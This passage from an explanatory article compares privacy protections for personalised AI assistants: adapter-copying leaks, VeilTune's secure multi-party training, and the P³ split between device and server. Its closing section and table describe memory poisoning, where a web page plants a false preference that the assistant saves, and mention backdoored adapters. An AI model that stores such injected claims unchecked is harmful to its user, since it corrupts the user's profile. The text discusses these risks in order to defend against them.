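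With SAP, a copy built from the results of a single training step on 32 examples agreed with the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test film reviews. The other two protocols reveal only the model's scores for each possible label, and copies made under them agreed about 94% of the time. The 94% figure overstates the leak, because on three of the four tasks, models that the data's owner trained alone agreed with the adapter up to 92.2% of the time. The leak was clearer on the fourth and hardest task, where copies agreed in 83% to 93% of cases and models trained alone agreed in at most 72%.

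VeilTune's own method keeps every intermediate result hidden by using *secure multi-party computation*, in which two parties calculate with numbers that neither can see. To hide the number 7, for example, one party could hold 62 and the other 45. These shares add up to 107, and dropping the hundreds leaves 7. Each share looks random on its own. The parties can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and training involves an enormous number of multiplications.

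Training on 32 film reviews took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. Over a slower connection, it took almost 28 hours. Accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points lower than with ordinary training on the four tasks. SecP-Tuning needed 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes for the film reviews, according to its own paper. All these tests used RoBERTa-large, a classification model much smaller than those behind current assistants, so the method is far from practical for a million personal adapters.

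The protection also assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that neither colludes with the third party that supplies the random numbers. The provider receives the finished adapter, so if the adapter was trained on Ana's messages, the provider could still test whether a particular message was among them. VeilTune doesn't cover such attacks.

### Keeping the profile on the user's device

If the model, profile and adapter all stay on Ana's phone, the provider and its other users can't reach them. But a phone can only run a small model. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, combine a small model on the user's device with a large one on a server. Their method, P³, keeps the profile on the device and sends the server only the question and the answer as it develops:

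1. The server's model drafts the next ten tokens without seeing the profile.
2. The small model reads relevant parts of the profile and calculates how probable each drafted token is.
3. It compares that probability with the probability of the token it considers most likely. If the ratio is at least 0.05, it accepts the draft. Otherwise it substitutes its own token and discards the rest of the draft.
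4. The device replaces recognised personal details, such as telephone numbers, with a marker before it returns the text to the server, which then drafts the next tokens.

Suppose the small model gives a drafted token a probability of 0.02 and its own best token 0.6. The ratio is 0.033, so the small model replaces the drafted token. On average, the small model wrote 9.2% of each answer.

Salemi and Zamani tested P³ on three sets of personal questions with two families of models. It achieved between 90.3% and 95.7% of the quality obtained by sending the profile to the server. The server's model reached about 85% without any personal information, so these figures make P³ look better than it is. P³ provided only about half the improvement that full access to the profile would have (56% with the Qwen models and 43% with Gemma).

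Two tests then measured how much the server could learn from the question and answer. In the first, another model had to choose one of five possible values for an attribute such as the user's occupation or religion. It was right 55% of the time from the question alone and 58.5% with P³. In the second, it had to pick the user's profile from five similar ones. It was right 22.5% of the time from the question alone and 24% with P³, compared with 20% by guessing.

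Each test had only 200 examples, so these increases are only seven and three more correct answers, and the true leak could be smaller or larger. The tests also examined one answer at a time, and an observer can learn more from a series of answers. Users can also reveal a good deal just by asking, as the result for the question alone shows.

P³ took 23.6 seconds per answer, including 4.9 seconds for the small model. These times are from a data-centre GPU, so a phone would probably be slower. The method also needs a server that can continue a partly written answer. The commercial services that Salemi and Zamani considered did not allow this. Running the larger Qwen model entirely on the user's side took 20.2 seconds but needed 32.4 gigabytes of GPU memory.

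A fully local system prevents other users of a server from reaching Ana's data, and anyone who wants a copy of her module has to get into her device. With P³, she still shares the server with others, but her profile isn't stored on it, so it can't leak from there. Neither arrangement protects her from an adapter she chooses to install, a document her assistant reads, or a caterer who sees what the assistant orders.

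### Poisoned text in a private assistant

Separating users keeps Ana's data away from other people, but it doesn't check what her own assistant writes to her profile. If she opens a web page with a false claim about her preferences, her assistant can save that claim whether it runs on a private machine or a shared server. Trusted hardware would then protect the false entry along with the true ones. She still needs a system that checks new memories, records where they came from and lets her delete them.

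Stronger separation may make those checks harder, because a provider that can't see Ana's profile can't search it for signs of an attack. A small model on her phone may also be a poor filter, since AM-Sentry's strictest screening worked much worse with a small model than with larger ones.

| Option | What it protects | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules on a shared server | Modules and knowledge that a user isn't allowed to use | Low; deleting a document means retraining one adapter | Shared caches, batches and memory; everything to the provider |
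| A separate machine for each tenant | Data from other tenants' requests | A full copy of the model per tenant and little or no batching | Shared logs and credentials; everything to the provider |
| Trusted hardware | Prompts and modules from the machine's operator | About 1% to 10% of throughput when well configured; much more if each user needs a protected machine | Side channels, physical attacks, forged or redirected attestation |
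| Joint training with VeilTune | The data from the provider, and the adapter from the data's owner | 2.5 hours and 3.9 terabytes per party for 32 short texts | Whatever the finished adapter reveals to the provider |
| P³ | The stored profile from the server | About half of the gain from personalisation; 23.6 seconds per answer | The question, the answer and what they imply |
| Everything on the user's device | The profile, adapter and prompts from the provider and its other users | A weaker model, or expensive hardware for the user | Theft of the device |
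| All of the above | | | Poisoned text, backdoors in adapters the user installs, and preferences visible in the assistant's behaviour |
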